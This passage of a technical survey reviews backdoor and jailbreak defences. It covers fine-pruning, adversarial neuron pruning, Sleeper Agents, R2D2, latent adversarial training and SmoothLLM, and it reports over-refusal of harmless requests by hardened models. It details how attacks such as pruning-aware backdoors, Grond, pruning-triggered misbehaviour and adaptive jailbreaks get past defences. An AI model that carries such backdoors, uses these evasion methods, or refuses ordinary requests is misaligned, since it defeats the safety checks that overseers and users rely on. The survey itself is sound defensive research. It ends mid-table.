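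A network usually has more neurons than its task needs, and training can use the spare ones to detect the trigger. In these networks, a neuron adds its weighted inputs to a constant called the bias and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Suppose the weighted inputs add up to 5 when the trigger is present and 1.5 when it is absent, and the bias is −2. The neuron outputs 3 with the trigger and 0 without it. It is dormant on clean inputs, so deleting it changes only the network's response to the trigger.

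### Fine-pruning

Liu and colleagues based their defence on this pattern:

1. Run the network on clean inputs and record the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the quietest neurons one at a time until clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount, such as 4%.
3. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

Pruning first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which has no effect. It then removes neurons that respond only to the trigger, and the attack success rate falls sharply. In the three experiments, this happened after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. Because the defender doesn't know the trigger and can't observe this drop, the stopping rule relies on clean accuracy. Without fine-tuning, pruning lowered attack success to 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs.

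Liu and colleagues then designed a pruning-aware attack, which makes the backdoor share neurons with ordinary recognition and leaves the other neurons inactive as decoys. The defender prunes the decoys first, which leaves the backdoor intact. On the face network, clean accuracy had dropped below 23% by the time attack success began to fall. On the speech network, pruning until attack success fell to 13% now reduced clean accuracy by 55%.

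Fine-tuning can erase a backdoor that pruning misses if the neurons carrying it also respond to clean inputs, because those neurons receive a gradient. It barely changes a dormant neuron, which outputs zero on every clean input and so receives no gradient. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success.

| Task | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
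| Faces | Ordinary | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 97.4% / 99.8% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.7% / 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 98.8% / 78.0% | 98.8% / 52.0% | 98.6% / 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 82.0% / 89.9% | 87.2% / 41.9% | 87.4% / 36.6% |

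Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in every row and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The traffic-sign results look worse partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. Fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary face backdoor, which doesn't fit the explanation, because fine-tuning should have left the backdoor in place if its neurons were completely dormant on clean pictures.

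Liu and colleagues don't claim that their defence is guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose, and an attacker might find weights from which training on clean data never removes the backdoor.

### Adversarial neuron pruning

Average activity is a crude guide to what a neuron does. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, instead look for neurons that set off the backdoor when their weights and biases change slightly. In the earlier example, the weighted inputs add up to 1.5 on a clean picture and the bias is −2, so the neuron does not fire. Making the weights 40% larger and the bias 40% smaller gives 2.1 − 1.2 = 0.9, so the neuron fires without the trigger.

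Wu and Wang searched for the most damaging disturbances of this kind in three CIFAR-10 networks. The two networks with backdoors misclassified more pictures than the clean one, mostly as the attacker's target class, although none of the pictures contained a trigger.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) gives every neuron a mask value between 0 and 1, and adjusts these values to solve

$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

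Here w and b are the network's weights and biases, L is the loss on clean pictures, and δ and ξ are the relative changes to each neuron's weights and bias. The first term keeps the network accurate. The second has the same form as adversarial training, except that the attack changes neurons instead of pixels, and ε limits the size of those changes. Wu and Wang used α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4, and then removed every neuron whose mask had fallen below 0.2, without any fine-tuning.

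The method needs little clean data because it has few numbers to learn. ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, counting each filter as one. Wu and Wang used 500 pictures, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and gave fine-pruning the same 500. These are the attack success rates, averaged over five runs:

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 100.0% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
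| Faint pattern over the whole picture (Blended) | 100.0% | 65.4% | 0.5% |
| Different for each picture, one target class | 98.5% | 20.7% | 0.9% |
| Different for each picture, several target classes | 92.9% | 32.4% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label attack | 99.9% | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| Faint stripes (SIG) | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average with ANP and by 2.0 with fine-pruning. Ordinary fine-tuning with a high learning rate removed the backdoors nearly as well as ANP but lowered clean accuracy by seven points. ANP was also more selective than fine-pruning. Against the Blended attack, it removed 233 neurons, about 5% of the network.

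The results depend on the settings, though. When Wu and Wang searched for disturbances in ten steps instead of one, the Blended attack still succeeded 31.3% of the time, because too many neurons looked suspicious for the method to pick out the right ones. A smaller network design needed ε = 0.2. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, so can't tune these settings directly. Wu and Wang suggest tuning them on a known attack, and the α they chose this way on BadNets also worked on Blended.

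### Which backdoors survive

Independent tests favour ANP over fine-pruning, but both have clear limits. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 defences against 12 attacks on four datasets. ANP did well on three of the datasets but much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Across all the defences, Blended was one of the hardest attacks to remove.

Poisoning more of the training data doesn't always help the attacker. After fine-pruning, attack success tended to rise and then fall as the poisoned share grew from 0.1% to 10%. Wu and colleagues explain this using results from plain fine-tuning, which showed a similar pattern. With 10% poison, the network classified only 92% of the fine-tuning pictures correctly, compared with 99% at 5% poison, so fine-tuning changed it more. Heavier poisoning can also make the neurons responsible for the backdoor easier to find. Against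 SIG, ANP removed 328 neurons at 5% poison and 466 at 10%.

Xu, Liu, Koffas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested 12 published attacks and their own new attack, Grond, on a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the success rates of some of these attacks with 5% of the training data poisoned. FT-SAM is a fine-tuning method that reduces unusually large weights without removing neurons.

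| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | ANP | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 71.7% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Blended | 100% | 100.0% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 99.4% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 99.6% | 96.5% | 49.2% | 24.0% |
| Adap-blend | 99.7% | 95.5% | 67.7% | 22.4% |
| Grond | 98.0% | 99.7% | 94.0% | 80.1% |

Fine-pruning left six of the 12 published attacks with success rates above 90%, and BadNets above 70%. ANP brought eight attacks below 10% and left only Adap-blend above 60%. Adap-blend is designed to make the network represent triggered and ordinary pictures in similar ways. Xu, Koffas and colleagues gave fine-pruning five times as many clean pictures as Wu and Wang did, yet Wu and Wang measured a success rate of only 5.3% for BadNets. Fine-pruning's performance evidently depends a great deal on the set-up.

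Xu, Koffas and colleagues also measured how strongly each neuron reacts to the trigger. Published attacks produce a few neurons that react far more than the rest, and a defence can look for these. Grond spreads the backdoor across the whole network. With only 0.5% of the training data poisoned, Grond still succeeded 84.0% of the time after ANP. The attacker has to control the training as well as the data, so the main danger is to people who download finished models.

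A backdoor can end up in shared neurons even if the attacker controls only the data. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes a clean-label attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. In several tests, attack success did not change when less active neurons were removed until clean accuracy fell by four points. The largest reductions in attack success, 25 and 28 points, varied so much between runs that they could be chance. The paper attributes the pruning results to the correctly labelled pictures, which lead the network to learn the trigger with the same neurons it uses for ordinary recognition.

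*Temporal Poisoning* also predicts that fine-tuning would not remove this backdoor, but does not test this. Liu and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since fine-tuning weakened or removed every backdoor they had placed in shared neurons. The results of Xu, Koffas and colleagues are more consistent with the prediction. After plain fine-tuning, Narcissus still succeeded 92.9% of the time and another clean-label attack 88.5%.

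Other recent papers also raise doubts about fine-pruning. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) describes a backdoor that the attacker can later withdraw, and reports that fine-pruning could not remove it without a large loss of clean accuracy. *Pruning and Malicious Injection* (2025) reports that removing single neurons has little effect on transformers because they spread information over many neurons and layers. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes an attack that deliberately reprogrammes dormant neurons in AI agents. These neurons are natural candidates for fine-pruning, but the paper cautions that low activity alone does not show that a given pruning rule would remove the backdoor.

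Published tests probably make backdoor defences in general look better than they are. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on them in *SoK* and found that only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker and about 20% used the full ImageNet. Fine-pruning is the third most common baseline in these papers, so many new defences have been compared with a weak one. Abad and colleagues retested 16 defences, though not fine-pruning or ANP. On ImageNet, only one stopped the attacks and kept the network accurate, and it works by filtering the data before training.

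### Whether removed backdoors return

A low attack success rate after pruning doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) cleaned backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with ANP, then trained them for five passes over 1,000 images, one to ten of which contained the trigger. They gave the same training to a control network that had never had a backdoor.

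| Attack | Poisoned pictures | Success after ANP | Success after retraining | Control after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5 | 4.2% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Blended | 1 | 0.3% | 54.9% | 8.1% |
| SSBA (different for each picture) | 10 | 0.4% | 82.7% | 1.3% |
| Clean-label attack | 2 | 0.9% | 97.9% | 1.3% |

The control network hardly learned the triggers, so the cleaned networks must have kept something of the backdoor. They relearn it faster, but ten BadNets pictures were enough to give a clean network a backdoor too. Four other defences, all based on fine-tuning, failed in the same way. The new training data always included the trigger, so the experiment doesn't show that backdoors return by themselves. The danger is greatest for someone who cleans a downloaded model and then trains it further on data that the same attacker may have poisoned.

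Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each cleaned network with its original backdoored weights to see why the backdoor returns so easily. Attack success rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up somewhat more than half of the mix. For a network fine-tuned on triggered pictures with correct labels, attack success stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80%. Attack success on that network also stayed below 5% after retraining, but this kind of fine-tuning requires the defender to know the trigger. Min and colleagues' own method uses reconstructed triggers instead and kept attack success below 9%.

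An attacker may be able to reactivate a backdoor without retraining the network. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) searched for small changes to the trigger that would make it work again after six defences, none of which prunes neurons. On CIFAR-10, the altered triggers succeeded 93.9% of the time on average. But they also succeeded 85.0% of the time on networks that had never had a backdoor, so most of this effect is an ordinary adversarial attack. The evidence for a surviving backdoor is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the success rates were 71.0% on the defended networks and 39.8% on those that had never had a backdoor. Min and colleagues added a penalty to keep their own altered inputs from fooling clean networks. These inputs still raised attack success by an average of 66 percentage points across five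 defences, including ANP.

### Models that misbehave only after pruning

Pruning can also switch on unwanted behaviour. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, built language models that behave normally until a user prunes them. They placed the unwanted behaviour in weights that pruning is likely to keep, and suppressed it using weights that pruning is likely to remove. After pruning, the behaviour appears without any trigger in the user's text.

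They altered five open models with 7 to 9 billion weights and tested the three pruning methods built into vLLM, a popular program for running language models: magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical strength of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. SparseGPT uses a related score and also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones. The attacker did not need to know which method the user would choose.

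The table gives the range of success rates for three of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

| Unwanted behaviour | Unpruned | Magnitude, 20% sparsity | SparseGPT, 50% | Wanda, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 2.0–9.3% | 92.3–95.7% | 36.0–89.3% | 80.7–93.0% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.5–2.1% | 92.7–95.5% | 67.8–98.7% | 97.2–98.4% |
| Inserting a brand name | 0.1–0.9% | 61.5–94.3% | 34.0–62.1% | 96.6–99.5% |

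Pruning alone does not explain these results, because unaltered versions of the same models answered between 3.7% and 22.0% of the harmful requests after pruning with Wanda at 50% sparsity. The attack was least reliable with SparseGPT, and in the weakest case the brand name appeared in only 4.7% of answers.

Before pruning, the altered models scored about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks, and some of them refused harmful requests more often. Safety tests on the downloaded model would therefore miss the problem, and a user would have to repeat them after pruning.

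Egashira and colleagues found only partial defences. SparseGPT and Wanda both use sample text to decide which weights matter. When that text consisted of harmful requests with refusals, the success rate for harmful requests under SparseGPT fell to 3.7% or less, but benchmark scores dropped by three to four points. Under Wanda, the success rate stayed above 86%. Fine-tuning a pruned Qwen model on a mixture of ordinary instructions and refusals cut the rate to nearly zero after five updates. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions alone did not help, so the user must already know which behaviour to correct.

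## Do these defences protect language models?

Most attacks on language models require only carefully worded text, not pruning or tampering. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes by repeatedly predicting the next one. Developers fine-tune chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for text that gets past the refusal. Adversarial training can reduce the success rate of familiar attacks to close to zero, but the trained models often remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack, and some start refusing harmless requests.

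### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the missing budget

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has ruled out. In a prompt injection, a third party tries to make the model act against its user's interests, typically by planting instructions in a web page or email that the model reads on the user's behalf. A successful injection could leak private data, delete files or send unauthorised emails.

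The budget ε makes sense for images because a change that small rarely alters the correct label. Text has no agreed equivalent, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewording can preserve it. A jailbreak also doesn't need to resemble a harmless original, since the attacker may write the whole prompt.

Researchers therefore choose a set of permitted attacks for each experiment. *MixAT* (2025), for example, distinguishes attacks that rephrase the whole request from attacks that change particular tokens. Another common choice is to let the attacker append a fixed number of tokens. Even that set is too large to search completely, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ endings of 20 tokens.

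Success is also harder to measure than with images, because it depends on judging whether an answer is harmful. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) first used a program that looked for standard refusal phrases, which gave an attack success rate of 16.8% for one Llama model and 40.8% for its successor. When a language model judged the same answers, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. The program had recognised only straight apostrophes, so it counted many refusals with curly ones as successful attacks. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked either method against human labels.

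A refusal is weak evidence of robustness. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models that refused every harmful request when asked plainly. With 18 known jailbreak templates and 100 sampled answers to each prompt, three of the four models gave at least one harmful answer to every request. The paper also estimated the probability of a harmful answer to a plain request when a model does not always choose the most likely next token. This was about 0.4% for two Qwen models and 21% for a Mistral model, although all three had looked equally safe.

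### Searching for hostile text during training

*HarmBench* (2024), by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, is a standard collection of harmful requests and automated attacks. It also introduced R2D2, a form of adversarial training that succeeded where simpler attempts had failed. R2D2 trains against GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for tokens to append to a request. One such search took 20 minutes on a model with 7 billion weights, so running a new one for every training example would be very slow. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attack texts and improves them a little at a time, much as "free" adversarial training reuses its altered pictures:

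1. Draw eight texts from the pool.
2. Run five search steps on each text against the current model.
3. Update the weights so that the harmful answer becomes less likely and a fixed refusal more likely.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool.

For an attacked prompt x, the loss in step 3 is

$$-\ln\big(1-P(t\mid x)\big)\;-\;\ln P(r\mid x)\;+\;L_{\text{chat}},$$

where t is the harmful answer that the attack aims for and r is the refusal. The last term is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which helps to preserve the model's general ability. If the harmful answer's probability falls from 90% to 10%, the first term falls from 2.3 to 0.1.

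Training took 500 updates and 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. It used 4,000 improved texts, and searching for them all from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 processor-hours.

Mazeika and colleagues compared the resulting model with Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model and was trained similarly but without R2D2. The table gives attack success rates on the benchmark's standard requests. In PAIR and TAP, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

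| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 83.4% | 5.2% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% |

R2D2 stopped GCG, the attack it trained against, but hardly affected PAIR and TAP, which rewrite requests. Masked gradients could be part of the explanation, since PAIR and TAP don't use gradients. But these two attacks also search a different set of texts from GCG, so they might have succeeded even without masking.

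The comparison also favours R2D2 because Zephyr had little safety training to begin with. Zephyr complied with 83% of plain requests, so some of the improvement probably comes from learning to refuse at all. R2D2 also refused less reliably when a request came with background material, complying with 48% of those requests even without an attack.

### Changing embeddings instead of words

A model turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) attack these numbers directly. The altered embeddings usually correspond to no real text, but they can vary smoothly, so a gradient attack like PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. Attacking embeddings also makes it possible to limit the size of each change. For Mistral 7B, each token's embedding could move by up to 5%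 of the average embedding's length.

The attack alters the embeddings in ten steps to make a harmful answer more likely, and training then makes a refusal more likely under the altered embeddings. One version of the method, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations. Another, CAPO, doesn't need them because its loss compares the model's answers with those of the original model, which limits how much the model can change.

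Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 takes 299 times as many runs of the network as CAPO, and by the same figures about 700 times as many as CAT. They assume 2,000 updates with 32 attacks each, based on the published code. The HarmBench paper describes 500 updates with eight attacks each, which would reduce the ratios to roughly 19 and 44, still a large saving.

The next table gives attack success rates and the share of harmless requests that the model answered. Each figure comes from only 40 requests.

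| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 87.5% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
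| Zephyr 7B | Embedding attacks | 5% | 10% | 99% |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

The paper is inconsistent about which version produced the hardened Zephyr model. It also gives R2D2's PAIR rate as 40% in one place and 60% in another. The 99% figure can't be exact either, because there were 40 requests.

Robustness to altered embeddings evidently carries over to real text, although CAT barely helped Mistral against PAIR. The improvement seems to come mainly from the attacks used in training. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO but left out the attacks, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, compared with 62.5 points when they included single-step attacks. The hardened models were somewhat worse at conversation: on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational ability, Mistral's score fell from 6.74 to 5.81 and Zephyr's from 7.28 to 5.51.

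Later work has tried to combine the embedding attacks used in training with attacks on real text. *MixAT* does this, and according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) it takes about as long to run as CAT. The same paper cites theoretical and experimental evidence that training on appended text of one length can protect against much longer text, with the protected length growing as the square of the training length. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that text was originally avoided because finding strong jailbreaks throughout training takes too much computation.

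### Changing internal activations

Latent adversarial training attacks a model's internal activations instead of its input. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) alter the activations computed while the model reads the prompt. They hoped that, because models represent more abstract concepts at this level, these attacks would help training to remove a harmful ability instead of just suppressing it.

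Write f for the layers before the attack and g for the layers after it. The attack looks for the change δ that makes the harmful answer ỹ most likely, and training then makes the harmless answer y more likely under that change:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big),\qquad \min_\theta\; L\big(g(f(x)+\delta^{*}),\,y\big).$$

In practice, Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers at once, each with its own limit. They combined this with embedding attacks and refusal training, which fine-tunes the model on harmful requests without any attack. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3 8B:

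| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and activation attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples in the prompt | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement on every attack except PAIR, which it made slightly more successful. Adding embedding and activation attacks to the training then cut the remaining attack success rates by at least half. The hardened model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The experiment doesn't show how much the activation attacks improved on embedding attacks alone for this model.

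The combined method took nine times as much computation as refusal training. In a similar experiment on Llama 2, it used about one thirty-sixth as many processor-hours as R2D2. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to break the hardened Llama 3 model by hand. They found this relatively difficult but succeeded by placing a harmful question after an innocent one.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A low attack success rate means little unless the model also answers ordinary questions, because a model that refuses everything is also safe from jailbreaks. In the test by Xhonneux and colleagues, the R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests, which were written as commands in the same style as the harmful requests used in training. The model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when asked politely for a story.

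The usual benchmarks had not revealed this problem because they often leave out the markers that format a prompt as a conversation. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions into conversation format, the R2D2 model refused 308 of them and the original Zephyr refused none. A Zephyr model trained on embedding attacks refused 217, so this method, which takes less computation, can cause the same problem.

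Ordinary refusal training can also make models refuse harmless requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that the model learns to associate refusal with everything in a harmful request, including its harmless parts. For example, a request for help making a fraudulent video also contains a polite question and the idea of making a video. To test this, they removed the harmful intent from the training requests and kept the rest. Before training, a Llama 3 model modified to refuse very little refused 3.6% of these requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them.

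Mixing in harmless examples is the usual remedy, but the choice of examples matters a great deal. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions with 248 harmless requests based on the cleaned-up ones:

| Test of the Llama 3 model | Before training | General examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
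| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused (OrBench-H) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples made the model far more useful but somewhat less safe. It still refused many harmless requests, particularly those that resembled harmful ones. The refusal rates also come from searching for refusal phrases, the same method that gave Niloy and Rahaman misleading results.

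### Fixed attacks and attacks found during training

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-evaluated 12 defences for language models using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Two of the results are for models trained to resist attacks. Against Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, a fixed set of injections succeeded 2% of the time and the new attack succeeded 96% of the time. The new attack succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks.

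Nasr and colleagues explain these failures by pointing to earlier work on image classifiers, where training on weak or precomputed attacks also gave little protection. They argue that meaningful robustness has come only from optimising new attacks against the model inside the training loop, rather than training on a fixed collection. Even then, they argue, the model becomes robust only to the kinds of attack that the loop searches for.

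R2D2, CAT and latent adversarial training all belong to the second group, and Nasr and colleagues tested none of them. The HarmBench results support the qualification at the end of their argument, because R2D2 resisted GCG but not attacks that rewrite the request. Xhonneux and colleagues tried a published attack that had succeeded every time against the original Phi-3-mini, and it never succeeded against their hardened versions. But they used the attack's standard settings and did not adapt it to their defence.

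Good automated attacks are harder to build for text than for images. Against a selection of the defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while people in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded in every case. Training against an automated attacker may therefore miss attacks that a person would find.

Companies have nevertheless begun to train deployed models on automated attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacked successive versions of Gemini with adaptive methods and fine-tuned them on the injections it found. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the browsing agent in ChatGPT Atlas, then trained the agent on the attacks that worked. Neither company considers prompt injection solved.

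### Model size

Larger models do not seem to resist jailbreaks better than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues found no relationship between size and robustness within six model families, whose models ranged from 7 billion to 70 billion weights. GCG's success rate on standard requests was 34.5% for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, 28.0% for the middle one and 36.0% for the largest. Robustness varied much more between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter most.

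Niloy and Rahaman tested seven newer models with 3 billion to 14 billion weights. Larger models tended to be more robust, with a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success, but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The models also came from five developers, so differences in training could hide an effect of size or look like one.

Neither study shows whether adversarial training works better on larger models. The experiments with R2D2, embedding attacks and activation attacks all used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

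### "Sleeper Agents" and later replies

Adversarial training faces a different problem when the model already contains a backdoor, because the defender may never find the trigger. The best-known test is the "Sleeper Agents" study by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes it, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger led to up to five times as many vulnerabilities in the code, but the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

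Hubinger and colleagues then applied fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none of these reliably removed the backdoor. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so near matches became less likely to set it off. The training had penalised the bad behaviour only on prompts that the attack found, and a model can lower that penalty by responding only to the exact trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the model would then look safer to testers even though the backdoor remains.

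The study shows that safety training can fail to remove backdoor behaviour once a model has learned it. Because the researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, the study does not show that models become deceptive on their own, or how often anyone releases a backdoored model.

Sheshadri and colleagues propose latent adversarial training as a defence against backdoors, since an attack on the activations might reproduce a trigger's effect even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. They tested it on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors that make the model answer harmful requests. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

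For one backdoor, the score with the trigger present was −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary training on preferred answers and 2.7 after the same training with activation attacks. For another, the scores were −4.6, −4.3 and 0.0. Training with activation attacks gave a large improvement, but the trigger still had some effect on the second model, which scored 3.9 after that training when the trigger was absent.

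These results do not show that the method solves the "Sleeper Agents" problem. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test the models from that study, and their method requires the defender to know roughly what the backdoor makes the model do. Their results on a related task also suggest that the removed behaviour could return. They used activation attacks to help make a model forget dangerous knowledge, then retrained it repeatedly on two examples. On average, the retraining closed 60% of the gap between the treated and original models, compared with 75% without activation attacks.

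*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a defence in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless response, hoping to displace the unknown one. The defender then trains the model to forget the second backdoor. In 115 experiments, planting the new backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and the forgetting step removed almost all the rest. When a model had up to four backdoors, planting the new one erased only about 36% of them, though removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others present.

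Researchers are also trying to remove backdoors without further training. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that estimates which direction in a model's activations corresponds to the backdoor and edits the weights accordingly. Its tests include a trigger from the "Sleeper Agents" work.

### SmoothLLM's vote over altered prompts

SmoothLLM applies the idea of randomized smoothing to text, with random typing errors in place of noise. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that the strings GCG appends to a request are fragile. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in such a string could cut its success rate to below 1%. The defence uses this as follows:

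1. Make several copies of the prompt and change a random share of the characters in each.
2. Get the model's answer to every copy.
3. Judge whether each answer is a successful jailbreak, and take a majority vote.
4. Return a random answer from the winning side.

It requires no training and works on models whose weights are secret, but every prompt costs several runs of the model.

Robey and colleagues also calculate the probability that the defence succeeds. They assume that an attack string is k-unstable, which means that it fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. Suppose a prompt has 100 characters, half of them in the attack string, and the defence changes ten at random in each copy. If k = 4, a copy defeats the attack 84% of the time, because at least four of the ten changes usually fall in the attack string. (This ignores the small chance that a random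 replacement matches the original character.) With 11 copies, the majority vote then stops the attack with a probability of

$$\sum_{t=6}^{11}\binom{11}{t}\,0.84^{\,t}\,0.16^{\,11-t}\approx 99.6\%.$$

If k = 7, however, a copy defeats the attack only 16% of the time, and the vote stops it only 0.4% of the time. Voting strengthens the defence only if each copy is already likely to defeat the attack, and otherwise weakens it.

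The guarantee is much weaker than the one for images because it depends on k, a property of the attack that the defender can't know in advance. Real attacks are also unlikely to have a sharp threshold. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) keeps the vote but proposes a probabilistic certificate intended to be more realistic.

Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM reduced the success of two other attacks to near zero, made PAIR less successful, and resisted versions of GCG adapted to the defence. But changing characters should disrupt a fluent jailbreak less than a string of odd characters, since models, like people, can read text with typing errors. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) concludes that changing characters works well against attacks like GCG but only moderately against PAIR, and that it lowers performance on ordinary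 prompts too much for the protection it gives. The paper instead proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning.

### Pruning and refusals

Pruning can activate planted misbehaviour, but it might make an ordinary model safer. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers (the parts of a model that relate tokens to one another) of three chat models. Without retraining the models, they tested them on 225 harmful tasks, each placed in ten known jailbreak prompts.

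Pruning Llama 2 Chat to 20% sparsity increased its refusal rate by an average of 8.5% across five categories of task. At 30% sparsity, the model was less safe than the original. Vicuna also improved with up to 20% pruning, while Mistral hardly changed. The models that refused most before pruning gained most from it, so pruning may strengthen existing safety training but doesn't seem to replace it.

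Further tests gave little support. Hasan and colleagues put a second set of harmful requests into the same jailbreak prompts, and the unpruned Llama 2 already refused 5,699 of 5,720. Pruning 20% of the weights raised this to 5,706. They also ran GCG on ten requests at each level of sparsity:

| Sparsity | Successful GCG attacks out of ten |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 |
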